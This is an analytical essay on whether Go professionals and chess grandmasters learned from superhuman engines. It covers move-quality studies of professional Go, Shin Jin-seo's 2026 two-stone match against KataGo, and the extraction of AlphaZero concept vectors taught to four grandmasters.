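None of this output is a reason. Suppose a player always adds a stone to protect a certain kind of corner group, and the engine prefers to play elsewhere. The player can enter an attack on the group, look at the engine's defence, and try other attacks until convinced that the group was safe all along. The player has then checked the lesson on the board. But suppose instead that the engine rates a move on the left side 4 percentage points above one on the right, and that both lead to quiet positions. The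 player now knows which move to prefer, but not which feature of the position makes it better. The player can guess at a principle and try it on other positions, or simply remember the preference. (Researchers later looked for such principles inside AlphaZero's network, as concept vectors.)

Shin Jin-seo, a South Korean who has been ranked first in the world, described how he uses engines in a 2021 interview that Choi and colleagues quote. He treats a fall in winning chances from 60 to 40 per cent as an error, and a fall from 80 to 20 as a critical mistake. He said that replaying games with colleagues had become "almost meaningless" and that engine training gave him "limitless help".

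### Moves alone or moves with analysis

Players saw AlphaGo's moves well before they could analyse with an engine of similar strength. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used this delay to ask whether moves alone had taught them anything. They collected 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. For each one, they had the public engine Leela Zero choose its own move in the same position, and calculated

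gap = V(position after the engine's move) − V(position after the human's move)

where V is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's winning chances. The average gap was 3.5 percentage points but the median was only 1.7, so a minority of bad moves accounted for much of the average.

The measure's response to engine-like play was checked using the games of a 13-year-old professional who had admitted consulting an engine during an online game in 2020. Her average gap over the first 50 moves of that game was 1.0 points, compared with 2.4 in her other games.

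The gap hardly changed in the 19 months between Lee's defeat and the release of Leela Zero in October 2017. After the release it fell markedly, but only in the first 50 moves of a game. It did not change between moves 51 and 140. Shin, Kim and Kim concluded that players improved only once they could observe the engine's reasoning.

South Korea's compulsory military service provided a comparison group. Players in the army had little time to study and no powerful computers, and their gap did not change significantly. Relative to them, other players improved by 0.28 points (standard error 0.09) after Leela Zero's release, and by 0.08 points (standard error 0.13) between AlphaGo's victory and that release. Military service had made no significant difference to the moves of players who served before AlphaGo, so absence from normal training is unlikely to explain the result.

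This is good evidence that access to engines mattered, but weaker evidence that seeing the analysis matters more than seeing the moves. The estimates for the two periods differ by 0.2 points, which is small given their standard errors. Public engines also offered far more moves than AlphaGo's published games did. Players could look up the best move in any position, including those they had recently struggled with, which might have helped even without the engine's estimates or continuations. The "reasoning process", as Shin, Kim and Kim call it, also consists of search results, which do not explain why one position is better than another.

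### Seventy years of opening moves

For a longer view, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, scored more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo as the judge and simulated 10,000 game patterns for each decision. Their measure of quality turns the gap upside down, so that higher is better:

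decision quality = 100 − (W_engine − W_human)

W_engine is the winning chance, in per cent, after KataGo's preferred move, and W_human is the winning chance after the player's move. If KataGo's move gives 54 per cent and the player's gives 51, the player's move scores 97.

They measured novelty once per game. If n is the number of the first move that creates a sequence never seen in any earlier game in the database, then

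novelty = 60 − n

A game's score is 60 minus the number of the move at which it departs from known sequences of moves, so a departure at move 10 scores 50 and one at move 25 scores 35. Shin and colleagues subtract from 60 because they studied only the first 60 moves of each game. They cite *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) as evidence that players' learning was concentrated in those moves.

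Decision quality was comparatively flat from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Novelty also jumped after 2016, even though every new game added to the stock of known sequences and so made novelty harder to achieve. To relate quality to novelty, Shin and colleagues estimated how quality changed for each game's first new move and for all other moves. The table gives quality relative to those other moves before AlphaGo, adjusted for player and move number.

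| | Before superhuman engines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

New moves used to be clearly worse than other moves and are now almost as good. They improved by about 1.1 points, nearly twice as much as other moves. But each game has only one new move, so if 60 moves per game are scored, new moves account for about 3 per cent of the total improvement. A new move could have led to better decisions later in the same game, which this calculation would miss. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement, though the title of their paper suggests that it did.

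Professional play can become more novel and less varied at the same time. If one player finds a new opening with an engine and everyone else adopts it, the first games to use it count as novel, but the profession becomes more uniform. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines professional games from 2003 to 2021 and concludes that AI advanced knowledge while reducing diversity. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) compares opening moves in 118,348 games played since 1600. It also finds a recent decline in diversity, but links it to a change in who plays whom, from many small groups of players to a few large ones. In its data, engines caused only a modest and short-lived disruption. However, it measures only the first two moves, and much of what players took from engines could have come later in the opening.

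### Which players and which phases gained

Choi and colleagues studied a shorter period and focused more on which players had improved. They used Leela Zero to score the first 30 moves of 25,033 major games played from 2015 to 2019, a total of 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals. They date the first public engine at least as strong as the best human to February 2017, when an update brought the engine Leela to that level.

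Before that date, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's choice. Afterwards, this loss fell by 0.756 points, or about 30 per cent. Mistakes of 10 points or more fell by 0.15 to 0.5 per game, and the largest single mistake shrank by 4 to 7 points.

The dates complicate the earlier conclusion about analysis and moves. If Leela was already strong enough in February 2017, players could have analysed with it during the last eight months of the period in which Shin, Kim and Kim found hardly any improvement. Choi and colleagues, however, found that quality rose immediately after the February update. The results may differ because one sample covers Koreans and the other covers professionals from all the major Go countries, but the disagreement leaves the exact start of the improvement uncertain.

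Players under 28 improved by 0.21 to 0.27 points per move more than older players, depending on the statistical model. When Choi and colleagues split the players into three age groups, teenagers improved most, followed by players in their twenties and then those aged 30 and over. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the study, uses slightly fewer games and finds the same average improvement. It also finds that players at every level improved and that less skilled players improved more.

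These averages do not show the range of individual players. In an essay on Go after AlphaGo, Henrik Karlsson first wrote that the weakest professionals had overtaken the strongest players from before AI. He then corrected this because he had mistaken the band on a graph, which showed the uncertainty around the average, for the range of players.

The gain also depended heavily on the phase of the game. Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison between younger and older players, including more of each game each time. The younger players' extra gain was 0.209 points per move over the first 30 moves but 0.053 over the first 180. If nearly all the games lasted that long, the extra gain between moves 31 and 180 must have averaged about 0.02 points per move, a tenth of the extra gain in the opening.

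Choi and colleagues offer two explanations. Early in the game there are more possible moves and players cannot work out the consequences, so they used to rely on conventions, which an engine could correct. Openings also repeat, so a professional who plays 100 practice games against an engine will see similar positions in the first 30 moves of all of them, while a position from the middle of the game may never come up again.

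### A player's objection

The second explanation is close to the claim that professionals have memorized the engine's openings. Based on several tests, Shin and colleagues concluded that memorization is not the full explanation.

- About 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's first choice. When Shin and colleagues left these out, the remaining moves still improved after 2016.
- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game had followed. The quality of moves 21 to 50 improved all the same.
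- Moves played just after an opponent had departed from the engine's line improved as well, although such a reply could not be part of a memorised sequence of best moves.
- When they added 600,000 moves from games between engines to the database, as if played before AlphaGo, the rise in novelty remained. Players were therefore not just repeating whole sequences that an engine had already played.

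In the September 2025 blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player who writes as tuesdaybornwhale argued that these tests look for the wrong kind of memory. Chess players memorise whole positions, whereas Go players memorise joseki, standard sequences for a single corner or side. These areas hardly affect one another in the opening, so a combination of four familiar corners can be new to every database while both players are still following memorised moves. The blogger cites a recent practice game that, by move 36, had been unique for 30 moves according to a database of 80,000 games, even though both players already knew every move they had made from the same local pattern.

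If this is right, we can infer little about memory from the 99 per cent figure, or from how players reply when an opponent departs from the engine's first choice. In the early game, engines often rate more than ten moves almost equally, and strong players know the usual answers to many of them. A player may therefore have learned a move from KataGo even if it is not KataGo's first choice.

The blogger objects more strongly to the choice of the first 60 moves. A full game lasts around 240 moves. In a typical tournament game, the blogger makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60, and few of those decide the game. Improvement that stops at move 60 suggests that professionals have copied patterns without understanding them well enough to play the rest of the game better.

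The evidence supports the blogger's view of where the improvement lies. Shin, Kim and Kim found no improvement between moves 51 and 140, and the figures from Choi and colleagues also support that view. The objection to the memorisation tests also seems sound, because none of them checks whether a move was familiar in its own corner. A better test would label each move by whether the surrounding arrangement of stones had appeared in an earlier game or in engine output, then compare the quality of moves in familiar and unfamiliar surroundings.

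The inference from "memorised" to "not understood" is weaker. A player who knows the sequences in all four corners still has to decide which joseki suits the stones elsewhere on the board, and which corner to play in next. Making these choices better would improve the opening even if every sequence came from memory. The blogger also knows particular players who have clearly learned from engines, though the averages cannot show how many others have.

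### What winning chances leave out

Measuring play by the chance of winning may hide some of the improvement after the opening. On an empty board, the blogger's computer gives White a 60 per cent chance of winning with 7.5 points of komi, the compensation for moving second, and 44 per cent with 6.5. One point of territory is therefore worth about 16 percentage points at the start of a close game, but almost nothing once one side has a 95 per cent chance of winning.

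The blogger uses this to argue that the decision quality index exaggerates opening mistakes, but accepts the index for comparing moves from the same stage of the game in different years. Even that comparison could mislead, because if better openings keep games close for longer, a mistake at move 100 now reduces a player's chance of winning more than it would have in an already lopsided game. Players could be losing fewer points of territory in the middle game while their measured gap stays the same. Scoring moves by expected points, which KataGo also estimates, would largely avoid this problem.

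### Were professionals already improving?

A long upward trend is unlikely to explain the improvement in move quality after AlphaGo. Choi and colleagues found that move quality improved by 0.007 points per quarter before February 2017, and by an additional 0.116 points per quarter afterwards. Their data cover only two years before the engine, but Shin and colleagues found a flat trend going back to 1950.

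Choi and colleagues also compared countries. Judging by internet searches, interest in AlphaGo was much lower in Japan than in China and South Korea. The three countries had similar move quality before 2017, but afterwards Chinese and Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese players. This difference is smaller than the overall gain, as one would expect if Japanese players also used engines, but to a lesser extent.

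Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied playing style in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* by measuring how far the groups of stones and contested areas on a board depend on one another. They placed an extra stone at random, used KataGo to estimate how the expected ownership of each area changed, and repeated this many times. If the expected ownership of many areas shifts together, a single move can affect several fights at once. They call the overall strength of these connections tension, and they added it up over the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026.

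Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its earlier level. Cerioli and colleagues link the start of the rise to early programs such as Crazy Stone. But those programs were far weaker than professionals, who had little reason to imitate them, so something else probably started the trend. AlphaGo and its successors may have strengthened it.

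Among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger, because beginners create many unstable groups by fighting at close quarters, so higher tension does not by itself indicate better play. The increase among professionals does suggest that their games have changed well beyond the opening. It is also consistent with the lack of measured improvement after the opening. In evenly balanced positions, human error rates still climb steadily into the late middle game, when many fights are unresolved at once, while engine error rates seem to stay low. Professionals may be playing harder positions about as accurately as they used to play easier ones, which would be a real advance that the average gap does not show. Nobody has yet compared move quality before and after 2016 at equal levels of tension.

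### An engine as both teacher and judge

All the quality scores come from engines of the same family that professionals train with. If a player copies an engine's preference that is only a matter of taste, or a mistake, the player's score still rises. Using another engine as the judge only partly helps, because even independently trained Go engines share a weakness in judging ring-shaped groups.

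Results of games between humans are a measure of play that an engine can't bias. In the data of Shin, Kim and Kim, winners had an average gap of 3.43 points over the first 150 moves and losers had one of 3.88, so moves the engine rates highly are associated with winning, though the difference is small. Choi and colleagues found that the younger players, who had improved more, also raised their chances of winning by about 3 percentage points relative to older opponents. The improvement in their moves accounted for part of the rise.

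This makes it unlikely that professionals have merely adopted an engine's style. But one professional wins and the other loses however well they play, so results between them can't show whether the whole profession got better, only whether some players gained on others. Players from different years would have to face an opponent of constant strength to show that. An engine with fixed settings could serve, provided the human has enough handicap stones to make the games close.

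### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul, starting each with two handicap stones. The stones were worth about 17 points of territory, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds for every move, and the organisers stopped its calculations while he was thinking.

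At 20 seconds a move, KataGo had less than 50 minutes in total for even the longer of the two games Shin Jin-seo won. Its hardware is less certain. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, an automatically generated news item, lists four RTX 3090 graphics cards. At the search speed that Wang and colleagues gave for high-end consumer hardware, 20 seconds would allow up to about 50,000 visits, hundreds of times as many as they estimated superhuman play requires. The time limits therefore heavily favoured Shin, but did not make KataGo a weak opponent.

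| Game | Winner | Margin | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KataGo | A heavy defeat for Shin Jin-seo | – |
| 2 (19 July) | Shin Jin-seo | 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 (21 July) | Shin Jin-seo | 11.5 points | 221 |

The details of the second game come from *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), which describes it as the first win by a professional over KataGo in an official game. The details of the third come from *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026).

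Shin Jin-seo had hoped to win all three games, but after the first he thought that even one win would be hard. So he opened the second game with the "flying dagger", a long joseki that fills a large part of the board early, to protect his handicap lead by leaving KataGo less room to catch up. Memorised openings were useful here because they left him fewer decisions to make against a stronger player, though the blogger regards such openings as the shallow part of what professionals take from engines.

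He also had reason to avoid fights. When a human opponent starts a risky fight or leaves a weak group undefended, a professional can suspect a mistake and try to punish it. 羊城晚报 explains that a human playing an engine is almost certain that it has an answer ready, which affects both the player's nerves and the choice of strategy. To check whether the engine has made a mistake, the player would have to read the fight to its end more accurately than the engine, which is rarely possible. Keeping the position simple removes the need to check, but the player also passes up chances to punish the engine's real mistakes, including any that come from its blind spot.

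The plan did not work perfectly in the second game. KataGo attacked fiercely in the middle of the game, and Shin Jin-seo said afterwards that he had thought at one point that he was losing. He found the right move, defended his territory and played the endgame without a significant error. The third game went more smoothly. According to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, he started 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning, and the two sides competed for territory without a major fight.

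The estimate before the first move was 99 per cent, although he had already lost one of two games from the same start. Such a number means little for a human because it is based on both sides playing as the engine would. The same mistaken assumption made a strong judge a poor manager in the simulated teams.

### What two stones measure

The human score of 2–1 looks like a recovery from the defeats of 2016 and 2017, but the games were not comparable.

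| Human side | Engine | Handicap | Result for the human side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Sedol, 2016 | AlphaGo | None | 1–4 |
| Ke Jie, 2017 | AlphaGo | None | 0–3 |
| Four leading professionals | ELF OpenGo | None | 0–20 |
| Various professionals, casual games | FineArt | Two stones | About 10% won |
| Shin Jin-seo, 2026 | KataGo | Two stones | 2–1 |

The nearest comparison is with casual games on the Fox server. According to an account in Lantz's *go lives*, the engine FineArt gives professionals two stones there and wins about 90 per cent of the time, slightly less against the very best. If Shin Jin-seo had also had a one-in-ten chance in each game, he would have won at least two out of three only about 3 per cent of the time, so his chance was probably higher. But the casual games allowed a minute per move, and he had five hours. He may also be stronger than the other professionals, and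 KataGo may have played better or worse than FineArt.

Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, since the result is compatible with a true winning chance anywhere from about 10 to 99 per cent. The gap between the best human with plenty of time and KataGo with very little is roughly two stones. It would presumably be larger with equal time, and larger still for an average professional.

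A handicap measures the gap between two players on the day they meet, but not how either became that strong. Shin Jin-seo credits engines with much of his progress, and he may be right, but nobody knows how Lee Sedol would have done in 2016 with two stones and five hours against the KataGo of 2026. Without such a baseline, we cannot tell how much of the match result is due to what professionals have learned from engines, and how much to one player's talent, the generous time limit and a good plan.

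The handicap is more useful as a comparison for the measured gains. A player makes 15 of the first 30 moves in a game, so an improvement of 0.756 percentage points on each adds up to about 11 percentage points of winning chances. At the blogger's figure for an empty board, 16 percentage points per point of territory, that is worth roughly 0.7 points of territory. A two-stone handicap is worth 17 to 19 points. The conversion is approximate because it mixes the scales of different engines, but the difference is too large for that to explain.

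The same arithmetic suggests that a professional who needs two stones against KataGo loses most of that margin after the opening, in positions that seldom repeat, where the studies have found little or no improvement. Before public engines, the average professional lost 2.47 percentage points on each opening move, or a little over 2 points of territory in the first 30 moves. Opening exactly as the engine does would have recovered only those 2 points.

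## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Go professionals could see which moves an engine preferred, but they had to work out the underlying principles themselves. In chess, a group at Google DeepMind tried to find such principles inside AlphaZero's neural network and teach them to four of the world's best players. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues described the experiment in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, and published a revised version in the journal PNAS in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

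### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) had already found that the network contained concepts familiar to chess players, even though it had been trained without human games.

When the network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe uses one of these lists to predict the value of a known concept, such as how many pawns White is ahead. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and bases its prediction on the total. McGrath and colleagues fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games, without changing the network, and tested the predictions on 30,000 other positions. Their concepts included the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation and 116 that they programmed themselves, such as whether a player can capture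 the opponent's queen.

The probes could predict many of the concepts well. They did poorly on an untrained network, so AlphaZero learned this information during training. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low for the first 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. Accuracy also rose from layer to layer until about the tenth of 20, then usually levelled off or fell. The later layers must therefore be choosing moves or computing something that the human concepts do not cover.

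A successful probe shows that information about a concept is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. Probes also can't find new concepts, because someone has to supply the concept's correct values first. McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether people could learn something from the network that no human already knew.

### How to find a concept without a label

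Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They represent it by a concept vector, a list of weights like those of a probe, which picks out one direction among the activations. To find these weights without labels, they used AlphaZero's search. For each position, the search produces the line of play that AlphaZero rates best, along with others it explored and rated lower. If the best line follows a plan, something should distinguish its positions from those in the lower-rated lines.

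Let z⁺(t) be the activations after t moves of the chosen line, z⁻(t) the activations after t moves of a rejected line, and v the concept vector. The product v · z, which multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, measures how strongly the concept is present. The method then solves this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t up to T

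where d is the number of activations in the layer and T is the length of the line. The constraints require the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen line as in the rejected one after every move. The quantity to be minimised, the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, favours vectors in which most weights are zero, so activations that are not needed drop out. The problem is convex, which means that a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

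Because the constraints cover a whole sequence of positions, the result describes a plan rather than a feature of one position. Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues also compared the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off later, after one move, two moves and so on. Each branch adds more constraints:

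v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every t up to T and every branching point j

They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between those may have been arbitrary.

Setting every weight to zero solves the problem as written, because both sides of each inequality are then zero and no vector has a smaller sum. That solution is useless, so a practical version has to require some minimum difference between the two lines. The example below uses a difference of 1 and a layer with only two activations.

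| | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (3, 4) | (1, 1) | (2, 3) |
| After move 2 | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (2, −1) |

If the concept vector is (a, b), the constraints are 2a + 3b ≥ 1 and 2a − b ≥ 1. With the first constraint alone, the smallest solution is (0, ⅓), which would place the concept entirely in the second activation. But after move 2 the second activation is lower in the chosen line, so this vector violates the other constraint. The smallest vector that satisfies both is (0.5, 0), which correctly gives weight only to the first activation, the one that is higher in the chosen line after both moves.

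The method can now use the vector to find more examples. A new position is a prototype of the concept if its chosen line also has a higher first activation than the rejected line after every move. Students see only a collection of these prototypes, because the method doesn't describe the concept in words.

One of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied in AlphaZero's network has 16,384 activations. A few dozen comparisons are far too few to determine a weight for each, so some vector will nearly always fit, even if the chosen lines have nothing meaningful in common. Schut and colleagues therefore expected many of their vectors to represent known concepts or to apply to only one position.

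The researchers first chose which positions and which layers of the network to search. They took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves, since the stronger version had presumably learned something late in training that the weaker one had not. To choose the layers, they fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmaster games through the network and counted the independent directions in the activations. In the last layer of the network's main body, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, a difference of 5 per cent. In the layer that produces the move probabilities, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544, a difference of 3 per cent. The researchers took these differences as a sign that AlphaZero's games might contain concepts missing from human play, and they searched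 both layers.

### Testing whether a concept can be taught

The first filter tested whether another program could learn the concept from its prototypes. Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training, as the student. They chose the latest version that preferred the same move as the finished program on less than 20 per cent of the concept's prototypes, so that the student could play chess but did not yet know the concept.

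The researchers randomly divided the prototypes into a training set and a test set. They trained the student's network until its move probabilities on the training set resembled those of the finished program, then counted how often the two chose the same best move in the test set. As a control, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, since any lesson from a much stronger player might help.

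In the examples Schut and colleagues published, students that had studied a concept's prototypes improved much more on new prototypes than students that had studied random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the first group reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play. The researchers report that this filtering stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

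A network can learn something from the surviving concepts, but part of what it learned was general. Student networks trained on one concept's prototypes also did better on random positions than those trained on random positions. The prototypes may simply have been better training material for chess overall. This matters for the human experiment, where a general improvement would look the same as learning the concept.

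The students were also very weak. Those in the published examples were versions of AlphaZero from 16,000 iterations into its training. For the 2022 study, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik assessed games by a version from about the same stage of a training run and found that it valued the pieces only crudely. A concept new to such a player could be familiar to any grandmaster, so a second filter had to test for novelty.

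### Testing whether a concept is new

For this filter, Schut and colleagues compared each concept vector with the activations from human games and from AlphaZero's games. They reduced each set of activations to its k main directions and found the combination of these directions that came closest to the concept vector. The remaining distance is the reconstruction error, and

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

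A positive score means that the directions in AlphaZero's games describe the concept better.

Suppose the concept is the vector (0.5, 0) from the example above, the main direction in human games is (0, 1), and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0.8, 0.6). The closest multiple of (0, 1) to the concept is the zero vector, so the human error is 0.5. The closest multiple of (0.8, 0.6) is (0.32, 0.24), which leaves an error of 0.3. The novelty score is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the concept passes for k = 1.

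Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of k they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. They report only percentages, but at these rates, 24 of every 1,000 candidates would pass the teachability filter and 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

The score measures whether an idea is missing from human games, but grandmasters may understand ideas they don't play. They may avoid the positions where an idea works, or be unable to calculate it accurately enough to risk it. The filter also represents human games only through AlphaZero's network, so it can't detect anything grandmasters understand about those games that the network doesn't capture. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that newly found concepts may be closely related to known ones, but argue that a familiar idea can still be new in the kind of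 position where AlphaZero applies it.

### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

The four participants are anonymous in the journal article, but the Lichess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* identifies them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have held some kind of world title. Kramnik co-wrote the 2022 study, so at least one participant already knew AlphaZero's play well.

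Each player studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they received four puzzles per concept. Each puzzle was a prototype position in which they had to choose a move and write down their reasoning. In the second phase, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's move and the main lines from its search. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned the puzzles to the first and third phases at random. They never named a concept or told the players which puzzles belonged together.

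The article's count of 36 to 48 puzzles per player includes the first-phase puzzles twice, because they reappeared in the second phase. Three players saw 24 different positions each, and the fourth saw 31. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before the lessons | After the lessons | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
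| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The article gives the fourth player's improvement as 6 points, which would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16. Either way, all four players improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The players praised many of AlphaZero's ideas, calling them "clever", "very nice" and "something new". They also found the positions hard, calling one "very complicated" and describing an idea as "hard to spot" even after seeing the solution. These comments show that the players found the moves interesting and unusual, but not that they recognised a common idea behind the puzzles.

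### A bishop move and a pawn

In one of the published puzzles, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, which brings it into play and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, to g5. Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. This gives the same position as the grandmaster's move, also with Black to play, except that the pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

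The reason for the detour appears a few moves later. Black castles, the players exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn on d4. Black then moves a knight to g4, which clears the way for a bishop to attack the queen. White takes the knight, lets the bishop capture the queen, and recaptures the bishop. White has given up the queen, worth 9 points on the usual scale, for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, worth 7. Players often sacrifice a queen to force checkmate or win back material at once, but here White goes on developing pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

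Schut and colleagues note that chess players have long known how to provoke a pawn into a weakening advance. They consider it new to use that weakness to justify a long-term queen sacrifice. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* questions whether the grandmaster lacked a concept at all. Strong players often see an idea but reject it because they miss a critical move in their calculation or misjudge which of several good ideas matters most. On this view, the grandmaster could have understood the point of the bishop move and overlooked only the capture on g4.

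The other published puzzle for this concept makes it even less clear what the player was supposed to learn. White makes a quiet queen move to d2 on move 21 and sacrifices the pawn on b4 five moves later, although this opens lines near White's own king. The grandmaster explained that the queen move stopped a black knight from reaching e4, protected a pawn and prepared the "not natural" advance to b4. In both puzzles, a quiet move prepares an unconventional sacrifice, but many puzzles unrelated to this concept would also fit that description.

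Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be obvious what the examples have in common. To find out, they measured how the new vector related to known concepts, and found links to controlling space and recapturing pieces, but these links don't define the concept. The player who studied it solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

A different test could separate learning a concept from calculating better. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a language model could teach a superhuman chess concept in conversation, making up quizzes to find gaps in the student's understanding. The student would then predict whether the concept was present in each of several new positions. A grandmaster could pass without finding the best move, or find the best move for some other reason and still fail. The paper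 gives this as an example of how such teaching might look and reports no experiment with chess players.

### How strong is the evidence of learning?

With only four players, chance is hard to exclude. If the lessons had no effect and each player's score was as likely to fall as to rise, all four scores would rise one time in 16. The results for individual concepts look more convincing at first, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept and a standard error of 0.12, which Schut and colleagues call statistically significant.

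That standard error seems too small. The changes add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles over 13 concepts, with eight increases, three ties and two decreases, which implies a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain would still be more than twice as large as 0.32, but this calculation assumes that the 13 results are independent, and several of them come from the same player. A player who had a good day in the third phase, or who had easier puzzles, would raise the results for three or four concepts at once. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one.

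Even if the improvement was real, the concepts may not have caused it. No players solved both sets of puzzles without the lessons in between, so nobody knows how much practice alone would have helped. The players may also have learned to expect strange answers. The researchers had picked positions in which a slightly weaker AlphaZero preferred a different move, and had discarded concepts on which the student network already did well, so the obvious move was probably wrong more often than in an ordinary game.

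Suppose, for example, that the most natural move is correct in 25 per cent of the puzzles, and that in the rest AlphaZero's move is one of two less natural candidates. A player who always chooses the natural move scores 25 per cent. After seeing a dozen solutions, the player might decide never to trust the natural move and to pick one of the other two at random, which would raise the score to 37.5 per cent. That gain of 12.5 percentage points would be more than half of the improvement in the experiment, without the player understanding any particular concept.

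Schut and colleagues discuss this possibility. They reply that top players routinely search for surprising moves and are therefore less likely than others to be influenced in this way, though they say the size of the effect is unclear. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Grandmasters already know that surprising moves exist, but they could learn only from the second phase how often such a move would be the right answer in this set of puzzles.

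The scores measure agreement with AlphaZero rather than the quality of the moves, because AlphaZero both taught the concepts and supplied the answers. A player who found a different move of equal value got no credit. Schut and colleagues also note that AlphaZero learned to play as well as possible against itself, whereas human players may choose moves that cause trouble for a particular opponent with limited time and energy. The scoring could count such a move as a mistake even if it would be sensible in a tournament.

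Another engine could settle part of this question by measuring, as in the studies of professional Go, how much worse the players' moves were than the best ones before and after the lessons. If the players had learned to find better moves, the average gap should shrink even on the puzzles where they disagreed with AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues published the puzzles but withheld the players' individual answers for privacy, so outsiders can check AlphaZero's solutions but not the grandmasters' moves.

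The study also didn't measure how long the improvement lasted, or whether it carried over from puzzles to competitive games. Puzzles are easier in one respect, because the player knows that the position contains something worth finding. During a game, a grandmaster has to recognize such a position without help, among perhaps 40 others, with the clock running.

However, the experiment may understate what grandmasters could learn from these concepts, because the lessons were limited. The players had limited time and only four examples per concept, without explanations. They also couldn't play their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it would respond, as Go professionals do when they study with an engine. Schut and colleagues suggest adding this kind of interaction and giving players more time.

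### Extending the method to other engines

Nobody appears to have repeated the lessons with other players. Outsiders cannot repeat the extraction exactly, because AlphaZero's code and games belong to DeepMind, but they can use Leela, its open-source counterpart. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applied the comparison of chosen and rejected lines to Leela's network. The researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break Leela's activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. This replaced solving a separate problem for each concept. The training favored features that distinguish the better line from the worse one, and the researchers reported new strategic concepts. These were interpretations of the network, and no chess players tried to learn them.

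*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different kind of network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers. McGrath and colleagues saw a similar change in AlphaZero, which supports the decision to look for unfamiliar concepts in the late layers.

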